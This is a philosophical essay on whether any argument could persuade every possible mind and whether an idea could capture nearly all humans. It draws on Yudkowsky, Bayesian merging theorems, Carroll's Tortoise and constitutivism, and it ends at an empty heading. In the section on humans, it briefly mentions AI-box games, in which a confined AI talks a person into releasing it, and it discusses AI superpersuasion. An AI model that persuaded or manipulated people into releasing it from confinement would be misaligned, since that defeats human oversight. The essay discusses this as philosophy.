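# Arguments that would persuade every possible mind, and ideas that could capture nearly every human

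## Two questions about what can persuade a mind

A universally compelling argument is one that would cause every possible mind to accept its conclusion. A possible mind here is any physical system that takes in information, forms beliefs and acts on them. The term covers humans, other animals, computer programs of many designs, and countless systems that nobody will ever build. The set of all possible minds is called mind-design space, and humans occupy a very small part of it.

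Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued in the 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that for any argument, some possible mind will take it in and remain unpersuaded. He was arguing against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at the right morality unaided because no intelligent mind could resist the argument for it. He conceded that there might be sequences of arguments that would compel any neurologically intact human, but remarked that this would be "hardly the same thing from a philosophical perspective".

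He made the remark because he was asking what validity, rationality and objectivity could rest on, and he concluded that they cannot rest on a power to convince everyone. On his account, compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments themselves. If some argument convinced every human being, we would learn something about human beings, but not yet whether the argument was any good. But a fact about human beings can still matter a great deal to them, and his concession raises a question that the essay leaves open.

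### The universal claim and the human question

The two ideas are easy to confuse in ordinary language, so some notation helps. Let M be the set of possible minds and H the set of humans now alive, a tiny subset of M. Let A be the set of arguments, and X the larger set of inputs of any kind, including images, slogans, stories and long conversations. C(m, x) means that taking in x causes the mind m to adopt the belief that x promotes.

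The universal claim is that for every argument there is a possible mind it fails to move:

∀a ∈ A, ∃m ∈ M : ¬C(m, a)

The human question is whether there is an input that moves at least a share 1 − ε of actual humans, where ε is some small number fixed in advance:

∃x ∈ X : θ(x) ≥ 1 − ε ?  with θ(x) = |{h ∈ H : C(h, x)}| / |H|

The population's susceptibility, θ, is the share of people the input would move. With roughly eight billion people alive, setting ε at 0.01 allows eighty million to remain unmoved.

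That allowance for holdouts matters because a single dissenter is enough to defeat a claim about everyone but has almost no bearing on the human question, which concerns what nearly all of a population would come to believe. *Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne, 2013) retells how the philosopher Peter van Inwagen once believed that there was a conclusive argument for Church's Thesis, a claim about which functions a mechanical procedure can compute. He then learned that László Kalmár, an important authority, had doubts about the argument and leaned towards thinking the thesis false. Van Inwagen was unwilling to call Kalmár mad or irrational, so he gave up his belief that the argument was conclusive.

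The two formulas differ in the order of "every" and "some". In the universal claim, "every argument" comes before "some mind", so the mind that resists may be a different one for each argument. In the human question, "some input" comes first, so the same input has to work on nearly everybody. The formulas also cover different sets of minds. An argument fails in M if a mind it doesn't persuade could exist, and Yudkowsky's proof describes how one might build such a mind. H contains only living people, who share one evolved design, so nobody can add a specially built mind to it.

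Both answers can therefore be "yes". Every argument may fail on some mind in M while some input succeeds on almost everyone in H. But the universal claim may also be true if humans vary so much that no input comes close to 1 − ε, so it doesn't settle the question about humans.

The order of the words also matters when only humans are considered. Perhaps for each person there is some input that would win that person over (∀h ∈ H, ∃x ∈ X : C(h, x)). This is a much weaker supposition than that one input would win over everyone, and it is all a persuader who studied each listener separately would need. Yudkowsky's phrase about sequences that would compel any intact human most naturally describes the same sequence working on everyone. The human question uses that reading and adds the allowance of ε.

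### Compelling, valid and sound

An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. It is compelling for a given mind when it causes that mind to accept its conclusion. The same argument can be compelling for one mind and not for another, but its validity and soundness do not depend on the audience.

A listener who fully understands a valid argument can still reject its conclusion by denying a premise, as a reader pointed out in the 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on the blog Overcoming Bias. People also often accept arguments that are neither valid nor sound.

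Readers who call an argument compelling may also mean that people *ought* to accept it. Ballantyne's paper tries to define this property under the name "knockdown argument". He begins with the definition that an argument is knockdown if and only if all the experts accept its conclusion on the basis of its premises. He rejects this definition because the experts might share a bias and all accept an argument so bad that outsiders could see its flaws, or some of them might never have heard of a perfectly good one.

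Ballantyne then considers defining a knockdown argument as one that anyone who understood it would be irrational not to accept. But suppose that Claire understands the argument and has excellent, though mistaken, reason to believe that she has just swallowed peyote. She reasonably doubts her grasp of the argument and hesitates to accept it. So the definition must also require that the person has no such grounds for doubting that she understands. Even with this condition, it would count some weak arguments as knockdown. Wilson rejects a weak argument without having any reason to reject it, which is a little irrational, but the argument is still weak. Ballantyne's working definition therefore requires that refusal be *strongly* irrational. An argument of this kind ought to produce agreement among those who understand it, but may fail to do so if they are biased or perverse.

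Even a knockdown argument in this sense can have a false conclusion. In the nineteenth century the best physicists agreed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous ether. No such medium exists, but Ballantyne thinks it plausible that they had knockdown arguments for it.

Much of the disagreement over the universal claim comes from confusing the causal sense of "compelling" with the "ought" sense. Another reader at Overcoming Bias objected that nobody had ever expected an argument to convince irrational minds, and that the serious position concerned sufficiently rational minds, but that position is about what minds ought to accept. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* starts with a similar confusion, in an exchange with someone astonished to hear that the universal claim extends to mathematics. It does, but this doesn't undermine mathematics, because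 a valid proof stays valid even if some possible mind is indifferent to it. From here on, "compelling" is used only in the causal sense.

### Good arguments and shared exploits

Taken literally, the human question is fairly easy to answer "yes", at least for people who can follow a simple demonstration. One example is the proof that two odd numbers add up to an even number. Any odd number is twice some whole number plus one, so we can write the two numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1), twice a whole number. Someone who doesn't know algebra can see the same thing with pebbles. If each odd heap is arranged in pairs, one pebble is left over from each heap, and those two pebbles make another pair. Nearly everyone who follows this accepts it, and there is nothing sinister in their agreement.

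The more troubling possibility is what may be called a shared exploit, an input that sways nearly all minds of one cognitive architecture in a way that would work just as well if its content were false. This distinguishes an exploit from an argument. A mind's cognitive architecture is its fixed organisation: its faculties, how they process information, and which information each of them can use.

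It is hard to persuade anyone of a falsehood with the pebble proof. Suppose someone tries to use it to show that two odd numbers have an odd sum. The last step requires one pebble to be left over, but the listener, whose agreement depends on checking this, can see two.

Scott Alexander drew much the same contrast in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on political persuasion published on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right, because logic done properly can only prove true things. He thought film-making gives that side no such advantage. A public health institute can make a moving documentary about a smoker who developed lung cancer, and tobacco companies can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos and whose life was saved by research they had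 paid for. Alexander assumed that with good film-makers both would convince equally well whatever the facts were. He did not measure this, but the two films illustrate what the test is meant to detect.

The test compares the actual input with a counterpart that promotes a false conclusion by the same route. Imagining the pebble proof itself with a false conclusion makes little sense, because arithmetic could not have been otherwise. People disagree about which moral and political ideas are false, so the nearest substitute there is to ask whether the same route would work equally well for the opposite idea.

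The route also depends on the listener. A pupil who accepts the result about odd numbers only because the teacher sounds confident would have accepted the contrary result from the same teacher. The same words can therefore work as an argument on one child and like an exploit on another. θ measures only how many people an input moved, so it cannot distinguish these cases. The truth of the conclusion is not enough to distinguish them either. The film about the smoker reaches a correct conclusion by a route that does not depend on its being correct, and the physicists who believed in the ether were wrong for good reasons.

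Most real persuasion probably falls between the pebbles and the films. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observes in *The Precipice* (2020) that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread and stick, and that it matters more where people encourage rigorous debate. Alexander is more pessimistic about logical debate. He thinks it is slow and works only on people who are willing to talk in good faith and able to follow, whereas narrative, rhetoric and even violence work on almost anybody. He offers this as an observation, not a finding, but if he is right, the inputs with the very highest θ are more likely to be exploits than arguments.

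### The long reflection

The human question would have unusually high stakes during the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible decisions such as how to settle other star systems. In Ord's three-part plan, quoted from his book in *What is existential security*, humanity would first reach a state in which the risk of destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low, then reflect, and only afterwards set about achieving that potential. The philosopher William MacAskill has also argued for a long reflection, and the reference entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether humanity could remove the great risks before reflecting without making some momentous and irreversible decisions along the way.

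The long reflection relies on people noticing and correcting their mistakes as they go, and capture would undermine this. An idea has captured a population when it controls the population's collective decisions and resists correction by further reflection. When a group makes a mistake, someone outside it can usually object. But the long reflection includes all of humanity, so the people who hold the mistaken belief would have to correct it themselves. Some holdouts would remain, perhaps tens of millions, but they would have to persuade a majority that considered the question closed. More time might not help either, if further thought only confirmed the belief.

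*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether people in the future will come to aim at what is good, describes "epistemic black holes" as one possible obstacle to a good outcome. These would be ideas so potent that merely considering them makes a person very likely to adopt them, and they might also discourage any later change of mind. The essay raises them only as a possibility, and evidence about human minds is needed to find out whether any idea could affect people this way.

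Much of the same essay argues that reflection by itself would tend to drive people's moral views apart. It treats present moral agreement as weak evidence of future agreement, because people have done so little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who leave the same spot are bound to be close together after ten metres, but a slight difference in heading can put them far apart after a hundred miles. If Forethought is right, near-unanimity after a long reflection would need an explanation. People might have found an excellent argument, or some moral truth might have drawn them together, a possibility the essay takes seriously but considers uncertain. Or they might have encountered an idea that exploits a weakness they share. They would find it hard to tell which, since people generally suppose they hold their beliefs for good reasons.

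## Why no argument moves every possible mind

### A copy that reverses its assent

Yudkowsky's main case for the universal claim is a thought experiment. An argument persuades a mind, and the mind's assent is a transistor's output going to +3 volts at time T. An engineer then builds a nearly identical machine with a tiny trapdoor under the transistor. At time T a "little gray man" climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which signifies non-assent. Up to T the copy has processed the same words through the same steps as the original, yet it remains unpersuaded. The engineer can do the same for any other argument, so no argument persuades every possible mind.

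The gray man is a whimsical device, and a few extra lines of code would serve equally well. The construction depends on the premise that assent is a physical event. If a physical system does one thing at time T after meeting an argument, then someone can specify another physical system that meets the same argument and does something else at T. Anybody who believes in a universally compelling argument has to explain what would prevent this. In Yudkowsky's telling, it would take a "little blue woman" who was never built into the machine, appearing from nowhere to strangle the gray man. A dualist, who thinks that reasoning happens outside the physical world, can reject the premise, and the construction offers no reason to accept it.

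Yudkowsky suspects that many people believe in something like the blue woman without noticing. They picture a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness that reads the mind's code and overrules it where it is mistaken. But a computer doesn't read its program and then decide whether to obey. A designer could add a routine that reviews the rest of the code and rejects parts of it, but that routine would also be code, and another designer could write it to reject different parts.

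The engineer has to put the gray man at whatever event amounts to adopting the belief, so that the copy's later reasoning and behaviour follow from the reversed state. Otherwise, a critic might say that the copy believes the conclusion and merely fails to report it, since one transistor could well control what a machine says without controlling what it thinks. If a belief consists of many events spread through the machine, the copy will need many gray men, and each one makes it less like the original.

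The claim that no argument moves every possible mind requires only that each argument fail to persuade some mind, which can be a different mind each time. A machine that resisted every argument, by reversing each assent it was about to give, may not count as a mind, since one could reasonably deny that it forms beliefs at all. But the copy that rejects the pebble proof about odd numbers can accept every other argument that the original accepts. It might even accept the same conclusion from a different proof, so its one isolated fault is a weak reason to deny that it is a mind.

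### Counting minds

Yudkowsky had given a different argument slightly earlier, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). He considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, which is about 125 gigabytes. There are roughly two to the trillionth power such specifications, a number with some 300 billion digits. Each one is another chance for "all minds do X" to be false or for "some mind does X" to be true.

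The count is of specifications, and most strings of a trillion bits would describe nothing that works. Suppose, though, that a vast number N of them do describe minds. If each one had an independent probability q of resisting a given argument, the probability that none of them resisted would be

(1 − q)^N

With N this large, the expression is practically zero unless q is extremely small. But if q is exactly zero, it equals one no matter how many minds there are. A large number of chances proves nothing if none of them can succeed. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers greater than two, and none of them is prime.

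Some universal claims about minds are true by definition. Every possible mind takes in information, because something that took in none would not be called a mind. Other universal claims follow from mathematical proofs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Therefore, no mind that is a computer program can do this.

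Yudkowsky wrote that somewhere in mind-design space there is a mind with almost any "logically consistent property". But someone who believes in a universally compelling argument thinks that no mind could consistently understand it and reject it, and counting possible minds cannot show that one could. The gray man example does show this, because it describes how a mind could do both. The counting argument is more useful for the advice Yudkowsky drew from it, to avoid generalising about all minds. He thought that people who do so usually imagine what they would do in the mind's place.

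A reader of the post asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind. Yudkowsky had counted human brains as minds but not natural selection, and had left AIXI, a theoretical design for an infinitely powerful learner, somewhere in between. He had also remarked that one could always declare anything that reasons differently to be "by definition" not a mind. Doing so would make the claim that no argument moves every possible mind false, but only by changing what the word "mind" means.

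### Two Bayesians and a barrel

Most people would call the reversing copy defective. In Yudkowsky's other example, two minds both follow Bayes's rule, a respectable rule for learning from evidence, and still disagree. A reasoner using this rule starts with a probability for each hypothesis, and these starting probabilities are its prior. After an observation, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

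Both minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. The first began by treating every possible proportion of red, p, as equally likely. After the five draws, its probability for each value of p is proportional to p⁴(1 − p), and its probability that the next ball will be red is the average of p under those new weights:

∫p⁵(1 − p)dp / ∫p⁴(1 − p)dp = (1/42) / (1/30) = 5/7

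The integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, after r red balls and w white ones, the probability that the next ball is red is (r + 1)/(r + w + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The rule assumes that the barrel is inexhaustible or that each ball goes back in after it is drawn, but the philosopher C. D. Broad found in 1918 that this assumption matters less than one would expect. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes his result for a finite urn without replacement. If every possible mixture is equally likely at the start, then after m black balls in a row the probability that the next is black is (m + 1)/(m + 2), whatever the size of the urn.

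Yudkowsky's second mind also obeys Bayes's rule but gives red a probability of only 2/7. He attributes this to a different prior belief about the barrel, without saying which. The mind would reach 2/7 if, for example, it were certain that the barrel started with six red and six white balls and that drawn balls are not put back. After four reds and one white are drawn, two red and five white balls would remain. Those draws are possible from such a barrel, so they give this mind no reason to change its belief about what the barrel originally held.

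A much odder mind also arrives at 2/7. It uses Laplace's rule backwards, giving red a probability of (w + 1)/(r + w + 2), so it expects a colour to become less likely the more often it has appeared. That expectation is sensible for a barrel that is running out of red balls, but it would be disastrous as a general approach, because each sunrise would make this mind less confident that the sun will rise again.

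Yudkowsky's *Priors as Mathematical Objects* explains how Bayes's rule can produce such different learners. A prior, as he uses the word, includes both a mind's opening estimate and everything it believes about how the observations are connected. Suppose three minds each give a probability of one half to the first ball drawn from an urn being red, and it is red. The first mind is sure that the urn started with five red and five white balls, so it lowers its estimate of red on the next draw to 4/9. The second uses Laplace's rule and raises its estimate to 2/3. The third started by giving equal probability to every possible sequence of colours, so its estimate always stays at one half, because on its assumptions no draw carries information about any other. Bayes's rule keeps each mind's beliefs consistent but does not make them correct, which Yudkowsky compares to having five city maps that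 agree with one another but not with the city.

With a suitable prior, a Bayesian reasoner can get from the evidence to any conclusion, and many philosophers have concluded that Bayesian reasoning must therefore be arbitrary. Yudkowsky thinks this complaint imagines an ideal student who has no assumptions at all but whom a good enough argument could still convince. In his view, taking every assumption out of a mind would leave a rock, which no argument could persuade.

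### When shared evidence forces agreement

Still, differences between priors might matter only for a while. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under fairly exact conditions, two Bayesians who watch the same events must come to agree.

Let P and Q be the probabilities that two minds assign to events in an endless sequence of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In other words, the first mind has not ruled out anything the second considers possible. Let dₙ be the largest gap, after n observations, between the two minds' probabilities for any event in the whole remaining sequence. This gap, called the total variation distance, is 0 when they agree on everything and 1 when they disagree completely. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture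 with proofs and simulations, states the theorem as follows: if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with probability one under Q.

The last three words matter because they limit the guarantee to the mind with probabilities Q, which can be sure that agreement will come. For both minds to be sure, the condition has to hold in both directions. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain that this means the two must agree on which events are possible. The two minds must also see the same endless stream of data and update by Bayes's rule.

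The barrel of twelve balls does not meet these conditions. It runs out, and the mind that is certain of six red and six white gives probability zero to a seventh red ball. If a seventh appeared, Bayes's rule would require that mind to divide by zero. Even if the barrel does hold six of each, the two minds' predictions need not move closer together. Suppose that after eleven draws, six red balls and five white ones are out. The certain mind knows the last ball is white, while Laplace's rule still gives red a probability of 7/13.

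An endless supply of balls does not guarantee agreement either. If balls are drawn for ever and 70 per cent of them are red, the mind that uses Laplace's rule will approach a probability of 0.7 for red, and the mind that uses it backwards will approach 0.3. Neither mind ruled out any finite run of colours, so no single draw can contradict either of them, but they disagree about the infinite sequence. The backward mind is certain that the proportion of red will settle at exactly one half, since it always expects the colour that is behind to catch up. The other mind started with its belief spread evenly over all proportions, so it gave exactly one half a probability of zero. QuantEcon shows that when each mind is certain of something that the other gives no chance, dₙ can stay at 1 for ever, even if both consider every finite history possible.

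Even when their priors allow two minds to come to agree, agreement can be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who starts by giving heads a probability of about 0.11 and an optimist who starts at about 0.89. Both watch a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by roughly one percentage point. But dₙ has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 points on some long-run events. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover this coin, because both minds gave probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. Their agreement follows from another theorem.

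Absolute continuity is enough for the strongest form of merging, but weaker forms require less. In *Compatible Measures and Merging* (1996), Lehrer and Smorodinsky found cases in which two minds' predictions approach each other in a weaker sense even though absolute continuity fails.

In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) compare Blackwell and Dubins's theorem with a real event. In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court nominee she had accused of sexual assault, both testified before a United States Senate committee. In a poll before the hearing, 42 per cent of respondents were unsure whom to believe. A few days afterwards, only 22 per cent were unsure, but 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford and 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The case illustrates well how people can disagree after the same testimony, but it is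 not a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem assumes an endless stream of data and people who apply Bayes's rule, whereas the hearing lasted one day and few of the viewers were applying the rule. The theorem also concerns predictions of future observations, and the viewers disagreed about a past event.

Freeborn and colleagues describe formal models that pose a more serious difficulty for anyone who expects evidence to bring people together. In these models, Bayesian agents agree about how reliable the evidence is and how the propositions depend on one another, but differ in how probable they find the background beliefs. New evidence can bring their overall beliefs closer together while moving their opinions on the proposition they disagreed about further apart.

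### The Tortoise and the missing rule

Priors are beliefs about the world, so it may not be surprising that minds can differ over them. In his 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Lewis Carroll imagined a listener whom even logic could not persuade. The dialogue appeared in *Mind*, then as now a leading British philosophy journal. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody published a reply during Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

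The Tortoise asks Achilles to consider a small piece of Euclid:

(A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic. Achilles sees that the Tortoise has not yet granted the step from A and B to Z, so he asks him to grant C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C, but then asks why A, B and C together require him to accept Z. Achilles has to ask for D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D as well and still does not accept Z.

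Achilles protests that Logic would now take the Tortoise "by the throat". The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds premise E to the notebook. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him there are several million more to come.

Achilles' mistake is to treat the rule of inference as one more statement. The rule he needs is modus ponens, which lets a mind infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Even if he adds a statement describing the rule, a mind still has to apply the rule to the statements it accepts. If a mind cannot do this at all, no premise will teach it to. The philosopher Peter Winch made a similar point in a passage quoted in Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, where he wrote that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

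The Tortoise therefore needs no gray man. Nothing inside him intervenes to reverse his assent, which simply never occurs.

The Tortoise may not really understand C. Part of accepting "if A and B, then Z" seems to be a readiness to conclude Z once one has A and B, and a creature that was never ready to do so might just be repeating the words. On that view, the Tortoise does not hold the beliefs he claims to hold, and he may not be a reasoner whom logic has failed to move. This objection is strong against a mind that never uses modus ponens, but weak against one that uses it everywhere except on this triangle, because the rest of that mind's behaviour is good evidence that it knows what "if" means.

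### Minds that have to function

A defender of universal arguments can concede all of this and say that nobody cares about such peculiar minds. A mind might not want to die, believe that the drink in front of it is poisoned, and still conclude that it should drink, but a mind that reasons this way would not survive long. If only minds that can cope with a moderately complicated environment count, then perhaps some arguments do persuade all of them, at least in mathematics.

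One reader suggested that a mind functions if it tends to get what it wants more often than it would if it didn't want it. This test avoids the circularity of calling a mind sane only when it accepts the arguments in question, because it doesn't depend on any particular argument. It also plausibly excludes a mind that always rejects modus ponens, or one that uses Laplace's rule backwards in a world where the past resembles the future.

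The requirement to function does not exclude the reversing copy, though, when the copy resists only one argument whose conclusion has little effect on how well it functions. A machine could run a factory for a thousand years while rejecting a single proof in number theory. Someone whose salary depends on not accepting an argument may even get more of what they want by remaining unconvinced. The requirement therefore supports the claim that every mind which copes with a complicated world must draw sound inferences much of the time, but not that any particular argument moves all of those minds.

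The defender's claim holds up better if it is limited to coherent Bayesians. If Z follows logically from A and B, the laws of probability require P(Z) to be at least as great as P(A and B). A coherent Bayesian therefore cannot be nearly certain of the premises and doubt the conclusion, as the Tortoise does. But this is true by definition of coherence, and a coherent Bayesian can still give the premises a low probability. Two coherent Bayesians can also disagree about what to predict from observations, as with the barrel, without either breaking the laws of probability.

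### Minds that act

A more ambitious reply, called constitutivism, tries to derive norms of reason, and perhaps of morality, from what it is to be an agent. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero, 2009) sets out its structure. The rules of chess are part of what chess is, so somebody who keeps moving the knight like a bishop is not playing chess. Constitutivists argue that someone who systematically ignored the requirements of practical reason would likewise cease to be an agent. A person can give up chess but, in a sense, cannot help being an agent, so those requirements bind everyone. In Christine Korsgaard's version, agency is the capacity for self-constitution, which means that an agent makes itself into a unified self through its actions.

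David Enoch objected in 2006 that this gives nobody a reason to care. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being very much like an agent but without the aim that defines agency. When told that it cannot act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent replies that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Enoch thinks the rules of agency bind only those who have a reason to be agents, just as the rules of chess bind only those who have a reason to play chess. Constitutivists would have to find that reason outside agency. If they appealed to a wider activity that included both agents and shmagents, Enoch could imagine someone indifferent to that activity too.

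Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. Playing chess, or doing anything else on purpose, is already a way of being an agent. And a person can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but anyone who asks whether agency is worthwhile is already exercising agency. Even someone who deliberates about suicide looks for good reasons and, having decided, takes steps to carry out the decision. A shmagent who challenges the constitutivist to justify the rules is therefore already following them. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks that constitutivists have even less to worry about, because their theory could be correct even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

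These are good replies to a shmagent who argues, but Ferrero readily grants that entities completely indifferent to agency can exist, and that human animals are not necessarily rational agents. Neither point undermines his project, since he wants to know what binds those who do ask for reasons. But a silent shmagent that takes in information, forms beliefs and behaves accordingly is a possible mind, and an argument from the nature of agency would not persuade it.

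Agents might not be persuaded either. Constitutivists hold that something that *systematically* fails to follow the norms is no longer an agent. They have good reason to tolerate occasional failures, because otherwise only perfect agents would exist and nobody could criticise an agent for falling short. An agent can therefore be bound by a norm and still sometimes remain unmoved by a flawless argument for it. Even if constitutivism succeeded completely, it would establish only what every agent ought to accept.

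It is also unclear how much content the norms would have. Ferrero defends only the claim that agency is inescapable and leaves open whether anyone can derive substantive principles from it. Kieran Setiya and other philosophers have argued that the bare features of agency are too thin to yield such principles. According to Paakkunainen, David Velleman's version of the view need not lead an agent to a moral life.

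### Why validity does not become arbitrary

Therefore, no argument would persuade every possible mind, as long as a system can hold one stubborn error and still count as a mind. This is also true if we consider only minds that function well, or only agents, because both can have isolated faults. It is false only if the definition of a mind requires accepting the argument, or accepting rules that leave no room for refusing it. The stronger claim that some single mind resists every argument is much less certain, because such a mind might have too few beliefs to count as a mind.

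None of this is a reason to doubt a valid argument, because the gray man can change the voltage in a transistor but not whether an argument is valid. He cannot produce a triangle with two sides that are equal to the same thing but unequal to each other. Similarly, somebody could tip the barrel over after the fifth draw and count the remaining balls. If two were red and five were white, 2/7 was the right figure for the next draw, however reasonable 5/7 had seemed.

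Nobody can justify logic, or a prior, to a mind that shares none of it. Even explaining what is wrong with the Tortoise requires modus ponens. But a rule is arbitrary only if some other rule would have worked just as well, and most rivals to modus ponens would not. A mind that went from "if P then Q" and "P" to "not Q" would reach a false conclusion every time its premises were true. People have to use their own reasoning to see this, as any mind would have to in order to check anything.

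## What the universal claim leaves open about humans

Even if every argument fails on some possible mind, an idea could still take over humanity. Yudkowsky left room for this in his half-joking remark about sequences that might compel any intact human. His example was the argument he uses "to make people let the AI out of the box", a reference to games in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. A footnote in the text on Read the Sequences adds "Just kidding." A small model is enough to show why both claims can be true.

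### A world of a thousand minds

Suppose there are only ten arguments and 1,000 possible minds, numbered 1 to 1,000, and that the first five minds are human. Mind 100 rejects the first argument, mind 200 rejects the second, and so on up to mind 1,000, which rejects the tenth. None of these ten minds is human. Every argument fails to persuade at least one mind, so the universal claim is true in this example.

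Nothing so far fixes how the five humans react. Here are two possibilities:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Argument 1 | Moves all five humans | Moves only human 1 |
| Arguments 2 to 5 | Move no humans | Each moves one human, a different one each time |
| Arguments 6 to 10 | Move no humans | Move no humans |
| Most humans that any one argument moves | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Does every argument fail on some mind? | Yes | Yes |

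In the first version, a single idea could persuade every human. In the second, no idea persuades more than one person, but someone who chose a different argument for each listener could still persuade all five.

A complete record of who accepts what would have 10,000 entries, one for each pairing of a mind with an argument. Only fifty concern humans. The universal claim requires ten refusals, which can all come from nonhuman minds. If they do, the claim is true for all 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) ways of filling in the human entries.

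It is therefore no evidence either way. Let U be the universal claim and T the claim that some input moves nearly all humans. An engineer could build the reversing copy however humans happened to react, so U would be true whether or not T is, and Bayes's rule gives

P(T | U) = P(U | T) P(T) / P(U) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T)

Whatever probability someone gave to T before hearing about U, they should keep it.

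The universal claim guarantees only that some possible mind would reject any given argument. That mind need not exist, and an idea has to work only on people who do. Similarly, a locksmith could make a lock that resists any given key, but that doesn't protect a town where every door has the same lock.

If one of the five humans rejected an argument and the other four accepted it, the argument would still have persuaded 80 per cent of them. An idea may control a population's decisions with much less support than that.

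### What a shared design can and cannot show

If Yudkowsky is right that compulsion is a property of minds, then whether anything compels humans depends on how human minds work, and thinking about machines with trapdoors won't reveal that. His physical picture of thought also implies that, chance aside, identical minds in identical states will respond alike to the same words, so if humans were perfect duplicates, whatever moved one would move them all.

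It would be just as wrong to infer from this that some input does move them all, since duplicates may agree in refusing. Suppose that each of the ten arguments has a 10 per cent chance of moving any given human, and that the arguments succeed or fail independently of one another. If the five people also react independently, a particular argument moves all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about one in 10,000. If the five are duplicates, the chance is

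1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

But if the 10 per cent is really zero, both answers are zero. A common design means that any weakness in one person is a weakness in everybody. That is a good reason to worry, but it does not prove that such a weakness exists.

Humans are not duplicates, and the reversing copy shows that even very similar minds can respond differently to the same input. Overall similarity between people therefore matters less than similarity in the part of the mind that the input affects.

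### Four conditions for capture

A shared weakness can lead to the capture of humanity only if an input exists that exploits it, someone finds that input, it reaches people in a form that works, and its effect lasts. The idea it promotes must also affect collective decisions. People found the pebble proof long ago, teachers convey it easily, and pupils go on believing it, but it doesn't affect collective decisions.

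One argument that such inputs exist starts from physics. The blog post *levels of superpersuasion*, which asks how much an AI could achieve just by talking, argues that if a person can perform an action, some brain state must be able to produce it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that any input could bring about that brain state. Experimenters have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to put light-sensitive proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it. Words and sounds might not be able to produce such specific brain activity.

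Adversarial examples are a closer parallel. These are innocuous-looking inputs that make an AI model give a particular output, and someone who knows the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can construct them. Comparable inputs could exist for people if human brains work in a similar way. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it depends mostly on that assumption, and nobody has anything like a list of weights for a human brain.

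Even if such an input exists, it could be very hard to find. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 500 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test on people, so a searcher would need a good theory of human minds or a quick way to learn from failures. According to *levels of superpersuasion*, conversation may reveal too little about a mind to guide the search. Similarly, two computers can show identical pixels while one runs Linux and the other Windows, and an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other. But people constantly invent, alter and repeat ideas, so they could find a potent one by accident, without knowing why it worked.

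Whether a message persuades people depends on more than its wording. The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues that arguments can change minds, but only under favourable social and epistemic conditions. Those conditions can fail badly, and Forethought's essay on moral convergence gives the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. An argument that would change someone's view after millions of years of reflection may not change it in the time they are willing to listen. Historical cults of personality also relied on physical distribution, with the leader's poster on every street corner. A persuader without access to the population would lack this, however good the message.

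An effect that fades would produce a craze rather than a capture. Suppose a message reaches each person once, at times spread evenly over a year, and convinces them for a week. Everyone believes it at some point, but only about 2 per cent believe it at any given moment. People who have not been influenced can also intervene. Rasputin gained great power over the Tsar and Tsarina of Russia, who believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, but others at court saw what was happening and murdered him.

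The probability that all four conditions hold is the product of their individual probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier conditions hold. Someone who thought each as likely as not would get (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real probabilities, but it shows how someone can be quite worried about shared weaknesses and still think capture unlikely.

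### Ideas that win over whoever considers them

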